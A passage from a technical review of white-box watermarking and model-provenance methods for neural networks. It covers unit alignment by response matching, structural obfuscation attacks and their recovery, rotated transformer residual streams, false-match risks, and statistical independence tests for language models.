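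The codes may have contributed too. For unit $o$ and trigger $t$, the formula printed in the 2023 paper assigns the level numbered

$$\left\lfloor\frac{o-1}{C^{\,t-1}}\right\rfloor \bmod C$$

where $C$ is the number of levels. With 128 units and two levels, the fraction is always less than 1 from the eighth trigger onwards, which is why, as the previous section noted, the later triggers add no distance between the codes. The first two units have different targets only on the first trigger, whether the owner uses 10 triggers or 100.

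In practice, the responses miss their targets by varying amounts, so the later triggers still carry some information, but only by accident. With random inputs, every additional trigger can help to separate the units. If the experiments followed the printed formula, they compared random inputs with a poor set of codes. A fairer test would give the optimised triggers codes that differ in about half of their positions, though random inputs would still take less computation.

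### The two decoders

The 2021 decoder and NeuronMap differ mainly in how they handle rescaling and duplicate labels. The storage figures are for 128 units, 100 triggers and four bytes per response.

| | 2021 decoder | NeuronMap |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment of responses | Rounds them to fixed levels | Keeps the measured values |
| Measure of similarity | Number of positions that differ | Distance after fitting a scale factor |
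| Effect of rescaling a unit | Can change its code | None on its best match |
| Two units with the same label | Possible | Impossible |
| Size of the stored record | 1.6 kilobytes | 51 kilobytes |

Li, Wang and Zhu suggested dealing with rescaling by normalising the network's parameters first or using fewer levels, although their experiments already used two, the smallest useful number. NeuronMap needs neither because it estimates the rescaling factor for each unit.

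The 2021 decoder has the advantage that a single response can't dominate the comparison. If fine-tuning raises one response from 2.5 to 20, the rounded code stays the same. In NeuronMap, the same change makes that response dominate the unit's row and may bring the row closer to another unit's.

Both methods depend on keeping the triggers secret. Li, Wang and Liew point out that an attacker who knows them could suppress the units' responses to those inputs without affecting normal use, though only by changing the network's architecture. An owner who suspects a leak can, with almost no effort, generate new random triggers and record the reference model's responses to them.

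### Spiking networks

In 2026, researchers applied response matching to two other kinds of model. *MeMark* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) watermarks spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in pulses over a series of time steps. Each unit accumulates incoming pulses in its membrane potential, an internal value that gradually decays. When the potential reaches a threshold, the unit sends a pulse and the potential resets.

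The owner's secret key consists of an input, a message, and the layer, unit and time step that hold each bit. Training pushes the selected unit's potential on the secret input above the threshold for a 1 and below it for a 0. The key lists units by position, so it fails if an attacker reorders them.

Riaño and colleagues first tested this on a small recurrent network with 128 channels and a 32-bit message. Reordering the channels hardly changed the network's outputs but raised the bit error rate, the share of message bits read incorrectly, from 0 to 0.438. To find the channels again, the researchers compared each channel's responses to a small set of ordinary inputs with those of the channels in the original watermarked network. They paired channels that responded similarly and updated the positions in the key. This took about 13 seconds and brought the error rate back to 0. They don't name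 the pairing algorithm they used.

The alignment uses neither the secret input nor the message, so it can't search for an order that happens to produce the right bits. As a check, the researchers aligned an unrelated network with the original and got 17 of 32 bits wrong, an error rate of 0.531, which is about what guessing would produce. For real copies that had been reordered and also fine-tuned or pruned, the error rate after alignment was at most 0.031, or one wrong bit.

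Another test used SpikeGPT, a language model with 215.4 million parameters, and 20 separate 64-bit keys. A claim needed at least 51 matching bits to pass. The keys matched 59.4 bits on average before the reordering attack. After it, the average fell to 32.6 and none passed. Alignment restored the average to 59.4, and all 20 passed.

In the small network, the alignment matched 82.8% of the channels correctly after ordinary fine-tuning, yet the message had only one wrong bit. The message occupies few of the network's internal states, so matching errors elsewhere don't affect it.

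In another test, an attacker trained the network to make its channels respond more alike. The alignment still matched 98.4% of them, but this is weak evidence that it resists such attacks. The training changed the network's loss by only 0.008, compared with 0.385 for ordinary fine-tuning, so it may have barely altered the network.

Rescaling works differently in spiking networks. Multiplying a layer's weights without changing its threshold alters when the units send pulses, and in the experiments this substantially changed the network's outputs. If the attacker multiplies the threshold by the same factor, the outputs stay the same. The message also stays the same, because the verifier only checks which side of the threshold each potential is on.

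### Hyperdimensional classifiers

*HDMark* (Poursiami, Tahmasivand and colleagues, 2026) watermarks classifiers that use hyperdimensional computing, a lightweight classification method for small devices. An encoder turns each input into a long vector, with 10,000 coordinates in the main experiments. The classifier stores one such vector for each class, called a prototype, and chooses the class whose prototype is closest in direction to the encoded input. The watermark is a small secret pattern added to the prototypes.

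An attacker can reorder the coordinates of the prototypes and flip some of their signs without changing any prediction, as long as they make the same changes to the encoder's output. The verifier reads the watermark by position, so after these changes it recovers only about half of the message bits, no better than chance.

HDMark recovers the original order of the encoder's output coordinates by matching responses rather than weights. The verifier feeds the same probe inputs to the original and suspect encoders and records their outputs. Each suspect coordinate is then matched to the original coordinate with which it has the highest absolute correlation over those inputs, and the sign of the correlation shows whether the attacker flipped it. The verifier undoes the reordering and sign flips in the suspect model's stored prototypes, then reads the watermark from them. Ordinary verification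 needs only the key and the suspect prototypes, but realignment also requires both encoders.

The one difference between correlation and GreedyPhi's measure is that correlation compares each response with its average over all the probe inputs, so adding a constant to a coordinate doesn't change the result. The same rule would suit sigmoid units, since flipping a unit's sign turns a response $r$ into $1-r$. The rule doesn't guarantee a one-to-one matching, because two suspect coordinates can have their highest correlation with the same original.

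Poursiami and colleagues tested three ways of training the prototypes on four datasets of images, spoken letters and human movement. A claim passed if at least 45 of the 64 message bits matched. The table shows the share of trials that passed.

| Training method | Before the attack | After reordering and sign flips | After realignment | With fine-tuning as well, after realignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
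| Vanilla | 100% | 0% | 95% | 90% |
| AdaptHD | 100% | 0% | 79% | 72% |
| OnlineHD | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The differences come mainly from the encoders. In OnlineHD's encoder, every coordinate varies with the input. In the encoder for the other two methods, about half of the coordinates have the same value for every input, so the verifier can't tell them apart, however many probes it uses. The watermark is spread over all 10,000 coordinates, and the ones the verifier could align were enough for most claims to pass. The constant coordinates may still differ in the random values stored inside the encoder, so comparing those values directly might identify some of them.

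## When units are added, split, removed or mixed

Alignment pairs each unit of the suspect model with one unit of the reference model, so it assumes that the two layers contain the same units. An attacker can make this assumption false by changing the size of a layer without affecting the network's output. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduces an attack of this kind, called neural structural obfuscation. It adds dummy neurons, which are units that don't change the network's output for any input.

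### Adding units without changing the output

The attack adds units in three ways:

- A unit has no effect if its incoming weights and bias are all zero, because it then never responds. It also has no effect if its outgoing weights are all zero, because the next layer then ignores it.
- A group of units cancels out if all its members have the same incoming weights, and therefore the same response, and their outgoing weights add up to zero.
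- An attacker splits a unit by replacing it with several copies that have the same incoming weights. The copies' outgoing weights add up to those of the original.

The attacker then shuffles the layer and rescales the units, so that copies no longer have identical weights. In convolutional layers, the attacker can also enlarge the filters.

The network from the first section, with units A, B and C, can illustrate all three. Suppose an attacker adds a unit D that has no effect, adds a pair of units E and F whose effects cancel, and splits B into B1 and B2. The attacker then multiplies B2's responses by 3 and F's by 2, and divides their outgoing weights by the same factors. In the table, the units are unshuffled and the triggers are the same as before.

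| Unit | Trigger a: (3, 3) | Trigger b: (1, −4) | Trigger c: (−4, 1) | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B1 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B2 | 3 | 18 | 0 | −0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| E | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| F | 0 | 6 | 6 | −1.5 |

For trigger b, the original network's output is −1·6 + 1 = −5. In the altered network, B1 and B2 together contribute 3 − 9 = −6, and E and F contribute 9 − 9 = 0, so the output is still −5.

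### Which copy is the original?

B2's row is three times B1's, and the same ratio holds for any other input because the two units' incoming weights and biases differ only by that factor. NeuronMap ignores scale when it compares rows, so both units match reference unit B perfectly, and no additional trigger can separate them. B1 has the same responses as B only because the attacker didn't rescale it. Neither copy is the original, since neither has B's outgoing weight of −1.

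Splitting a unit into two copies doesn't matter for some watermarks. If the mark depends on the unit's responses or incoming weights, the owner can use either copy after correcting its scale. If it depends on the outgoing weights, as in Uchida's scheme, the owner has to add the copies' weights together. Each entry in Uchida's vector belongs to a channel of the previous layer, so splitting that channel divides the entry between the copies.

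Li and colleagues designed NeuronMap on the assumption that added units will not respond like original ones. This is reasonable for E and F, whose rows aren't proportional to any reference row. But if E came first in the file, GreedyPhi would still match it to reference unit C, the closest in direction, and the real C would have to take another label. The owner can avoid this by instead searching for the best suspect row for each reference row and discarding the rows left over. Split units violate the assumption by design, so this search finds several perfect matches for the same reference unit.

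Li and colleagues' 2021 decoder has a similar problem because it gives every suspect unit the label with the nearest code, however distant. An owner could instead reject readings that are far from every code. Suppose any two codes differ in at least 80 of 160 positions and the owner accepts at most 39 errors. If an unrelated unit's readings were as random as coin flips, the chance of accepting it would be less than one in 100 million (this report's estimate). Real units are less random, but the rule would probably still exclude most cancelling groups. It wouldn't exclude split units, because their readings can be entirely correct.

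### The effect on ownership checks

Yan and colleagues tested the attack on nine watermarking schemes, using networks that classify images, generate them or write captions for them. The attack did not change how well the networks performed. Eight of the nine verifiers couldn't run because the marked layer no longer had the expected size. The researchers therefore removed the units with the smallest weights until the layer was back to its original size, and then read the message. In most cases, increasing the number of units by less than 5% was enough to make verification fail.

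Yan and colleagues also tested DeepJudge, which compares the hidden responses of two models position by position. After they had restored the original layer sizes, units with no effect and cancelling groups pushed all four of DeepJudge's hidden-response distances above their cutoffs. For example, cancelling groups raised the average response difference to 259.20, far above its cutoff of 1.79. Split units left all four distances below their cutoffs, with an average response difference of only 0.03, so DeepJudge would still have recognised those copies, although Yan and colleagues conclude that it fails under the attack. The difference of 0.03 suggests that most of the remaining units were still in their original positions and at their original scale.

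Looking for unusual weights is an unreliable way to find the added units. In a talk on the paper, Yan and colleagues said this approach was about 50% accurate. Units with no effect were easier to find because their weights included zeros. Split units were the hardest to find because their weights come from a real unit.

### Finding and merging the copies

A defender who knows how the attack works can look for proportional weights instead. Yan and colleagues describe a procedure that starts with the first hidden layer. It divides each unit's incoming weight vector by its length, merges units whose vectors are then identical, and adds up their outgoing weights. If the total is zero, it deletes the merged unit.

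The procedure has to work from front to back because units added to one layer give the next layer's units extra incoming weights. These weights can differ between copies of a unit, so the copies' incoming weights aren't proportional until the defender has cleaned up the earlier layer. The copies' responses are proportional even before the cleanup, because the extra contributions cancel within each unit. This is an advantage of identifying units by their responses, although Yan and colleagues don't use it.

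CANON, a recovery method from the 2026 preprint *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, does use it. It feeds a fixed set of probe inputs to the suspect model and records a summary of each unit's response, such as a channel's average over all pixels. It then groups units that are activated by exactly the same probes. Each unit's activation pattern is a two-level code with a threshold of zero. In the example, B1 and B2 have the code 110, and E and F have 011.

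Unrelated units can share a code, so the program also checks whether the ratio between two units' responses is the same on every probe, within a tolerance. It estimates the ratio by the median, so a few unusual probes have little influence. It then multiplies each unit's outgoing weights by its ratio to a chosen representative and adds them up:

$$w'=\sum_j \alpha_j w_j$$

With B1 as the representative, the ratios are 1 and 3, and the merged outgoing weight is 0.5 + 3·(−0.5) = −1, B's original weight. For E and F, the total is 3 + 2·(−1.5) = 0, so the program deletes both. It also deletes D, which never responds, leaving A, B and C.

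In modern image networks, several later layers may take input from the same unit. The program deletes a group only if its outgoing weights add up to zero in each of those layers. After merging units, it rewrites the weights of every layer that uses them. If a shortcut adds two sets of units together, both sets must keep the same layout.

### The two measures of recovery

In their preprint, Jiang and colleagues tested CANON on four convolutional networks trained on MNIST, using the same nine watermarking schemes as Yan and colleagues. They simulated attacks with each kind of addition and with mixtures, increasing the number of units by 20% or 50% at each step. The attacker also shuffled units and rescaled them by factors between 0.6 and 1.4. A further experiment used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, with increases of up to 100%. Recovery usually took about ten seconds and did not change accuracy. CANON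 left every layer's size unchanged in unattacked watermarked networks.

The claimed 100% recovery rate depends on having the original network for comparison. The main measure compares each recovered unit's incoming weights with those of every unit in the reference model. A greedy algorithm pairs the units, and the network passes if every pair matches within a tolerance, allowing for differences in order and scale. Every network passed. On ResNet-18, the largest relative difference was zero to four decimal places. This is strong evidence that CANON removed the added units without damaging the original ones.

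The fallback measure runs the watermark reader directly on the recovered network, without aligning it to the reference. On ResNet-18 with 20% more units, the reader got only 36% to 61% of the message bits right for eight of the nine schemes, where guessing would give about 50%. For these eight schemes, the score rose after recovery in only 18 of the 40 cases, although Jiang and colleagues write that it typically improves.

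To find out why, they repeated the test without shuffling or rescaling. The table shows the percentage of message bits read correctly for four of the schemes. DeepSigns takes its message from average responses, and the other three take theirs from weights.

| Scheme | Cancelling groups, shuffled and rescaled | Cancelling groups only | Split units, shuffled and rescaled | Split units only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
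| Uchida | 58 | 100 | 43 | 58 |
| DeepSigns | 48 | 100 | 50 | 59 |
| Greedy Residuals | 50 | 51 | 52 | 55 |
| RIGA | 98 | 97 | 99 | 97 |

When the units had not been shuffled, Uchida's scheme and DeepSigns worked again after CANON deleted the cancelling groups. They still failed when units had been split. Jiang and colleagues explain that merging the split units can itself change the order of units, because the choice between equivalent copies is arbitrary.

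The preprint doesn't explain why RIGA was an exception. The preprint's false-positive test covers only the owner's watermarked networks, so it doesn't show whether RIGA would also find its message in an unrelated network after the same treatment.

### Why the owner still needs the reference model

Merging restores the network except for the original order and scale of its units. If CANON had used B2 as the representative, the recovered unit would have responses of 3, 18 and 0 and an outgoing weight of −1/3. This unit contributes the same amount to the output as B. The suspect model contains no record that the original scale factor was 1 or that B was the second unit in the file. A watermark that depends on the original order or scale therefore remains unreadable even if CANON has removed every added unit.

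Yan and colleagues found the same with their own merging procedure. It removed all the added units, but the error rates, adjusted so that a watermark fails above 50%, stayed between 52% and 62%. They attribute this to the unknown scale of each unit, but that can't be the whole explanation. IPR-GAN had the highest error rate of the nine schemes, even though it reads only the signs of a layer's scale parameters, which don't change when the parameters are multiplied by positive factors. The likely cause is the loss of the units' order.

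Yan and colleagues say that a defender with the original model could recover both the order and the scale of the units by comparing parameters. An owner who has that model can first merge units, which makes a one-to-one match possible again, and then put the remaining units in order with NeuronMap or by comparing weights. After that, the watermark reader works as usual.

### Limits of CANON

CANON rewrites only fully connected and convolutional layers. It doesn't carry changes through attention, in which a network combines information from different parts of its input, or through layer normalization, which subtracts the average of all the units from each one. An attacker can't simply add units where layer normalization is applied either, because they would change the average, and with it all the normalized values and the network's output. For example, if three units respond with 1, 2 and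 3, adding a unit that never responds lowers the average from 2 to 1.5. But a transformer also has hidden units between its normalization steps, which an attacker can split as usual. Jiang and colleagues tested only convolutional networks.

They also didn't test what happens if the attacker trains the network after adding the units. In training, the updates to a unit's incoming weights depend on its outgoing weights, so copies with different outgoing weights gradually become less alike. After enough training, their responses may no longer be proportional within CANON's tolerance. A looser tolerance would find more of these copies but might also merge original units that happen to respond similarly.

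### Removed units

Removing a unit usually changes the output, unless the unit never responds or other units can replace it exactly. It also moves every later unit in the file up one place. If an attacker deletes the tenth of 128 units, a verifier that relies on position reads the wrong weights from the tenth position on.

Alignment can correct this shift, but NeuronMap fills the gap with a row of zeros, so a missing unit looks the same as one that never responds. To find missing units, an owner should look for reference rows without a close match instead of accepting the best available one. CANON's main measure depends on the worst pair, so it would fail if even one original unit were missing.

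Someone who knows the triggers could also make a unit look missing by suppressing its responses to them.

### Rotated coordinates in transformers

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, represents each piece of text as a vector. Each block of layers takes this vector as input and adds its result to it. The vector that runs through the network this way is called the residual stream, and the numbers in it have no individual identity.

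ReLU prevents mixing in an ordinary hidden layer, but the only nonlinear step in the residual stream is normalization. Many models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by a multiple of its length. An orthogonal matrix $Q$, which rotates or reflects a vector, doesn't change the length, so

$$\frac{Qx}{\lVert Qx\rVert}=Q\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

An attacker can therefore rotate the whole stream by replacing each weight matrix $W$ that reads from it with $WQ^{\mathsf T}$ and each matrix $V$ that writes to it with $QV$. This leaves the output unchanged, by a theorem that *QuaRot* (2024) credits to Ashkboos and colleagues, who published it earlier that year. *ARO* (2026) stresses that the same rotation must apply to the input embeddings, every layer and the final output layer.

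Here is an example with two coordinates. Let the stream contain (3, 4), and let

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\-0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

The rotated stream contains (5, 0). After division by the length, the original vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the rotated one is (1, 0). Suppose a unit in the next layer has incoming weights (2, 1), so its sum for the original vector is 2·0.6 + 1·0.8 = 2. The attacker changes its weights to (2, −1), and the sum for the rotated vector is 2·1 − 1·0 = 2 again. The unit responds exactly as before, but each coordinate of the stream is now a mixture of the original two, so neither corresponds to the original first coordinate.

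RMSNorm usually includes a learned factor for each coordinate, which the attacker must first absorb into the neighbouring weights. Layer normalization needs one more step because subtracting the average treats one direction differently from the rest. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows how to move the subtraction into the neighbouring layers, leaving a network that uses RMSNorm. It also shows that the stream can gain extra coordinates in the same way, so the number of coordinates need not match.

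*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that rotation preserves the output too, and notes that such changes can generally go undetected. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) uses the same property of normalization to show that no one can tell from the outputs which rotated version produced them, since all the versions give the same outputs. A copy may also have a rotated stream even if nobody tried to hide its origin, because QuaRot uses rotation to let language models run with 4-bit numbers.

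An attention layer compares two sets of vectors, called queries and keys, to decide which parts of the text to combine. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) shows that rotating both sets together similarly leaves their comparison scores unchanged. Some ways of encoding word positions act on particular coordinates of these vectors, which restricts the rotations that preserve the scores.

The hidden units of the feed-forward blocks, the two-step layers between the attention layers, keep their identity. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the rotation cancels before the activation function and reappears only in the block's output. The next table compares the three places.

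| Part of the transformer | Can an attacker mix its coordinates? | What an owner can match |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Yes, with one rotation for the whole network | The space as a whole |
| Queries and keys | Yes, by rotating both together | The comparison scores |
| Feed-forward hidden units | No | Each unit |

A trigger fed in at the network's input can therefore still identify a feed-forward unit in a rotated copy. The unit's incoming weights are harder to use because they depend on the stream's coordinates. If a watermark relies on those weights, the owner has to estimate $Q$ as well as reorder the units.

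With the reference model, the owner can find the rotation by comparing the stream's contents in both networks. Solving for the whole matrix was a poor way to find a reordering, but it suits a rotation, in which every entry can be nonzero. The owner needs about as many independent vectors as the stream has coordinates, but doesn't need that many texts, because each text supplies one vector per token.

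## When the models do not share an origin

An owner who aligns a modified copy with the original wants to know which original unit each unit of the copy came from. Every unit has such an origin unless the attacker added it, so the question has a correct answer. If two networks started from different random weights and were trained separately, their units have no shared history. One can still ask which units are most alike, but some may have no counterpart. Matching algorithms such as GreedyPhi and the Hungarian algorithm return a complete list of pairs in both cases, because they pair each unit with the best match available, however poor.

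A high correlation between two units' responses is weak evidence of a match if it comes from few triggers and many candidates. Correlation measures how closely two lists of responses rise and fall together, with 1 for a perfect linear relationship and 0 for none. Suppose two layers have 128 units each, and all their responses are independent random numbers from a normal distribution. Over 10 triggers, a unit's correlation with its best match in the other layer is typically about 0.76. This falls to about 0.25 over 100 triggers and 0.08 over 1,000.

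### Shared and unshared units

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, studied what separately trained networks have in common. (This Li is not the developer of NeuronMap.) They trained four image classifiers with the same architecture on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, starting from different random weights. The networks' accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. The researchers ran them on the whole ImageNet validation set and correlated each unit's responses with those of every unit in the same layer of another network. For convolutional layers, they used the responses at all positions in each channel.

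They paired the units in two ways. Semi-matching gives each unit in one network its most correlated partner in the other, so several units can share a partner. One-to-one matching uses each unit once and maximises the total correlation. In the first convolutional layer, which has 96 units, the semi-matching correlations ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3, so some units had near-perfect counterparts and others had no close match. Average correlations were highest in that layer and lowest in the fourth of the five convolutional layers.

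For most units, the two methods chose the same partner. Where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often much worse. Li, Yosinski and their co-authors suggest that the networks may devote different numbers of units to the same subject. If one network uses six units for faces and the other uses five, the sixth has to be matched with an almost unrelated unit. The one-to-one rule helps to correct mistakes when the suspect model is a copy, but it can force wrong matches between models that don't share an origin.

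A unit may lack a counterpart even when the other network represents the same information. The researchers found that small groups of units in different networks can represent the same information but divide it differently among the units, so no one-to-one pairing within such a group is correct. They also repeated the matching with mutual information, which can detect relationships that correlation misses. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same, so the choice of measure probably doesn't explain the results.

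Similar statistics for a whole layer are not evidence that networks share an origin. Average responses varied widely between units within a network, but the distribution of these averages was almost identical across the four networks.

### Uses that do not need a true match

Matching the units of separately trained networks can be useful even if no matched pair comes from the same original unit. In *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment*, Tatro, Chen and colleagues (2020) looked for a path of gradual weight changes from one trained network to another along which performance stays high. Reordering one network's units to correlate with the other's made better paths easier to find and raised the average correlation between corresponding units in every layer.

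Tatro and his co-authors got the same alignment from 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 inputs for networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. An alignment based on chance correlations would probably have changed as they added inputs. But two units that learned the same feature separately would also stay paired, so a stable alignment doesn't show that the networks are related.

In *Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment*, Uriot and Izzo (2020) combined the weights of two networks to produce a third. When they aligned the units first, the new network had a lower validation loss than the two it came from. They caution that many units only capture noise in the data and have no clear counterpart in the other network.

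Uriot and Izzo also tried canonical correlation analysis, which finds correlated combinations of units instead of correlated pairs. This suits layers that divide the same information differently among their units, but it is also more likely to find a relationship by chance, especially when there are few inputs relative to the number of units. To reduce this risk, they either discarded directions in which the responses varied little or penalised large coefficients.

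### Keeping only mutual matches

Another approach leaves doubtful units unmatched. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) looks for shared units in image networks with different architectures and purposes, including classifiers and image generators. The method works as follows:

1. A generator produces 1,600 images, which the researchers also feed to the other network.
2. They resize the channels' grids to the same dimensions and correlate them over all images and positions. They compare units from every layer, because the same feature may appear at different depths.
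3. They keep a pair only if each unit is among the other's five most correlated units.
4. To compare more than two networks, they keep the generator's units that have a partner in every other network. They then group units that respond alike.

This typically left about 50 shared concepts, a small number for networks with thousands of channels. They included object outlines, animal noses and the colour red.

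Requiring a mutual match still leaves many chance pairs. In a random 128-by-128 table, about 64 entries are the highest in both their row and their column, so about half of the units would have a mutual best match by chance. If each unit may have five neighbours, as in *Rosetta Neurons*, about three quarters of the neighbour relationships in a random square table are mutual. The large number of images and positions gives better protection, because it brings chance correlations close to zero. But the published rule has no minimum correlation, so a mutual pair can still be weakly correlated.

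The researchers also used the pairs to reconstruct 5,000 real photographs with a generator, by searching for inputs that produced similar images. Adding a term to the search that rewarded matched units for responding alike raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of how accurately the pixels match, from 13.99 to 15.42. The pairs came from generated images, so their success on photographs suggests that they reflect more than chance. However, the baseline used no pairs, so a comparison with randomly chosen pairs would be needed to show how much of the gain came from having the right ones.

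### Comparing activation regions

*Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, the 2026 preprint, compares units by the inputs that activate them. It records whether each unit is active on each input in a large sample, which is equivalent to a two-level code with a threshold of zero. The Jaccard distance between two units is then the number of inputs that activate exactly one of them divided by the number that activate at least one. If inputs 1, 2 and 3 activate one unit and inputs 2, 3 and 4 activate another, the distance is 2/4, or 0.5.

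Inputs that activate neither unit don't affect this distance, so two rarely active units don't look similar just because both are usually off. The method compresses the long codes with MinHash, pairs the units with the Hungarian algorithm, and averages the distances between paired units.

The preprint tests the method on two networks with two inputs and 32 hidden units. Each learned to classify points as inside or outside an ellipse, with about 99% accuracy. Over 16,000 points, the distances between paired units ranged from 0.005 to 0.825, and half were below 0.1. With the compressed codes, 28 of the 32 units had the same match as in the full comparison. The other four had distances above 0.3 in the full comparison, so small measurement errors changed only weak matches.

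The preprint reports an average distance of 0.156 for the full codes and 0.170 for the compressed ones, and describes this as fairly high similarity. However, the individual distances it lists average about 0.18 in both cases, so some of the published figures must be wrong. The preprint also has no control. In a network with two inputs, each unit is active on one side of a straight line. By a rough calculation, two sets of 32 lines drawn at random angles through the centre of a disc would have an average distance of about 0.2 after matching, so the trained networks may be no more alike than random ones of the same size.

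### False matches in ownership tests

A false match is more serious if an owner uses it to accuse someone of theft. Reordering and rescaling a suspect model's units before looking for a watermark makes the model more like the original, even if it is unrelated. In the NeuronMap paper, Li and colleagues define a distance that measures how alike two weight matrices can become in this way:

$$d(W_1,W_2)=\min_{\phi_1,\phi_2}\left\lVert\phi_1W_1\phi_2-W_2\right\rVert$$

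Here $\phi_1$ reorders and rescales the layer's own units, and $\phi_2$ does the same for the units of the previous layer. If the distance between two unrelated networks is small, a verifier may mistake one for a copy of the other.

Matrices with few nonzero entries are the easiest to make alike. Consider

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\2&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}5&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

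Swapping the rows of $W_1$ puts 2 and 3 on the diagonal. Multiplying the first row by 2.5 and the second by 1/3 then gives $W_2$, so the distance is zero.

Reordering and positively rescaling the rows and columns of one matrix usually can't turn it into an unrelated matrix if neither contains zeros. In a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the diagonal entries multiply to 4 and the others to 6, a ratio of 2/3. Rescaling doesn't change this ratio, and reordering either preserves it or inverts it to 3/2. The matrix with rows (1, 4) and (1, 1) has a ratio of 1/4, so the two can't be made equal. A larger $n \times n$ matrix has $n^2$ entries but only $2n-1$ independent scale factors, so unrelated dense matrices are unlikely to match. If pruning leaves both matrices with a single nonzero entry in each row and column, and these entries are all positive, the matrices can always be matched.

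Li, Wang and Liew pruned copies of a watermarked autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. They used NeuronMap with 100 random triggers to align the weights of a 75-unit layer, first with the watermarked original and then with an independent autoencoder. As they pruned more weights, the distance between unrelated networks fell. Above 60% pruning, the distance no longer distinguished related networks from unrelated ones.

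A layer that keeps 40% of its weights is still much denser than the matrices in the extreme case, so ease of matching may not be the whole explanation. Removing weights also lowers the norms of the matrices, which can reduce the distance between them however their entries are arranged. Dividing each distance by the matrices' norms would help separate these effects.

Li and his co-authors reply that such heavy pruning usually ruins a network. Pruning 60% of the parameters lowered LeNet's accuracy by 55.0% and ResNet-34's by 86.7%. They add that sparse weights don't necessarily make the responses sparse, especially when an attacker doesn't know the triggers. They therefore consider the risk insignificant in practice.

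The accuracy figures only partly support this conclusion, because they don't cover the autoencoder in which the problem appeared. They also seem to describe random pruning without retraining, and an attacker can retrain a pruned network to recover some of its accuracy. The risk looks small for ordinary dense networks, since aligning independent networks didn't make the verifiers accept more of them, but an owner would need to measure it separately for heavily pruned ones.

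### Controls and held-out triggers

An owner can measure the risk of a false match by aligning unrelated networks with the reference model in exactly the same way as the suspect model. MeMark tested one unrelated network, and 17 of the 32 message bits were wrong. NeuronMap used 20 unrelated networks for each architecture.

The number of controls limits the strength of the evidence. If a suspect model is as unrelated to the reference as the controls are, it has about a 5% chance of matching the reference better than all 20 controls do. With 999 controls, the chance would be 0.1%. The controls also need to resemble the suspect in architecture, training data and sparsity. Networks trained on the same data can share many features, so comparing a suspect with controls trained on different data could make an innocent developer look guilty.

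The owner can also choose the pairs with one set of triggers and measure their correlation on a held-out set. In the random example with 10 triggers, the typical correlation would fall from 0.76 to about zero. The units of a real copy would stay strongly correlated, but so would the near-perfect pairs that Li, Yosinski and colleagues found between separately trained networks. Held-out triggers therefore protect against chance matches but can't establish a common origin, which also requires controls.

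### Testing whether language models are independent

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues use unit matching to test whether two models are related. They call two models independent if the models' random starting weights were independent. Two models can be independent in this sense even if they learned from the same text or one learned to imitate the other's outputs.

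The tests give a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the models are independent. One test, for models with the same architecture, uses the units' positions in the file. Ordinary training treats all hidden units in a layer alike, so every order is equally likely, and the best matching between independent models puts the units in a random order. If one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, most units match the unit in the same position.

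To measure how closely the matching follows the file order, the researchers use the Spearman rank correlation. For $h$ units, where $d_i$ is the difference between unit $i$'s position and its partner's, the correlation is

$$r=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{h(h^2-1)}$$

If five units match positions 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5, the squared differences add up to 2 and $r$ is 0.9. If they match positions 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2, the sum is 26 and $r$ is −0.3. The researchers convert $r$ to a p-value for each block of the network and combine the results.

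The experiment used 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, which form 69 related and 141 independent pairs. The inputs were random token sequences. The table shows some of the results for Llama 2 7B and a measure of how much the models' outputs differ, where values closer to zero mean a larger difference.

| Compared with Llama 2 7B | Related? | Output difference (logarithm) | p-value from matching responses |
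|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | No | −11.10 | 0.25 |
| Amber | No | −10.69 | 0.88 |
| Code Llama 7B | Yes | −10.62 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma 7B | Yes | −10.24 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

The two related models differ more from Llama 2 in their outputs than the two independent models do, so comparing outputs alone would give the wrong answer. Unit matching correctly identified all 69 related pairs. It recognised Llemma as related to Llama 2 even after fine-tuning on 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the number used in Llama 2's original training. A similar test, which matches units by their weights, showed that Miqu 70B, a leaked model from the company Mistral, is related to Llama 2 70B.

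### Testing shuffled models

Shuffling the hidden units defeats this test, so Zhu and her co-authors developed another, which compares two matchings with each other instead of with the file order. It relies on a common type of feed-forward unit that has two sets of incoming weights, called the gate and up weights. For an input $x$, the unit's response is

$$\sigma(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x)$$

where $g$ contains the gate weights, $u$ the up weights, and $\sigma$ is an activation function.

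The researchers match the units once by $g\cdot x$ and once by $u\cdot x$, then calculate the Spearman correlation between the two matchings. Shuffling a copy's units moves both sets of weights together, so the matchings still agree. Between independent models, they should agree only by chance. This resembles a check with held-out triggers, except that it holds out half of each unit's weights instead of some of the inputs.

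The test gave p-values of at most 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ for all 69 related pairs. For the 141 independent pairs, the p-values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be for independent models. But unlike the test based on position, this test has no mathematical guarantee. If two models separately learned the same unit, both matchings could pair it correctly and make the models look related.

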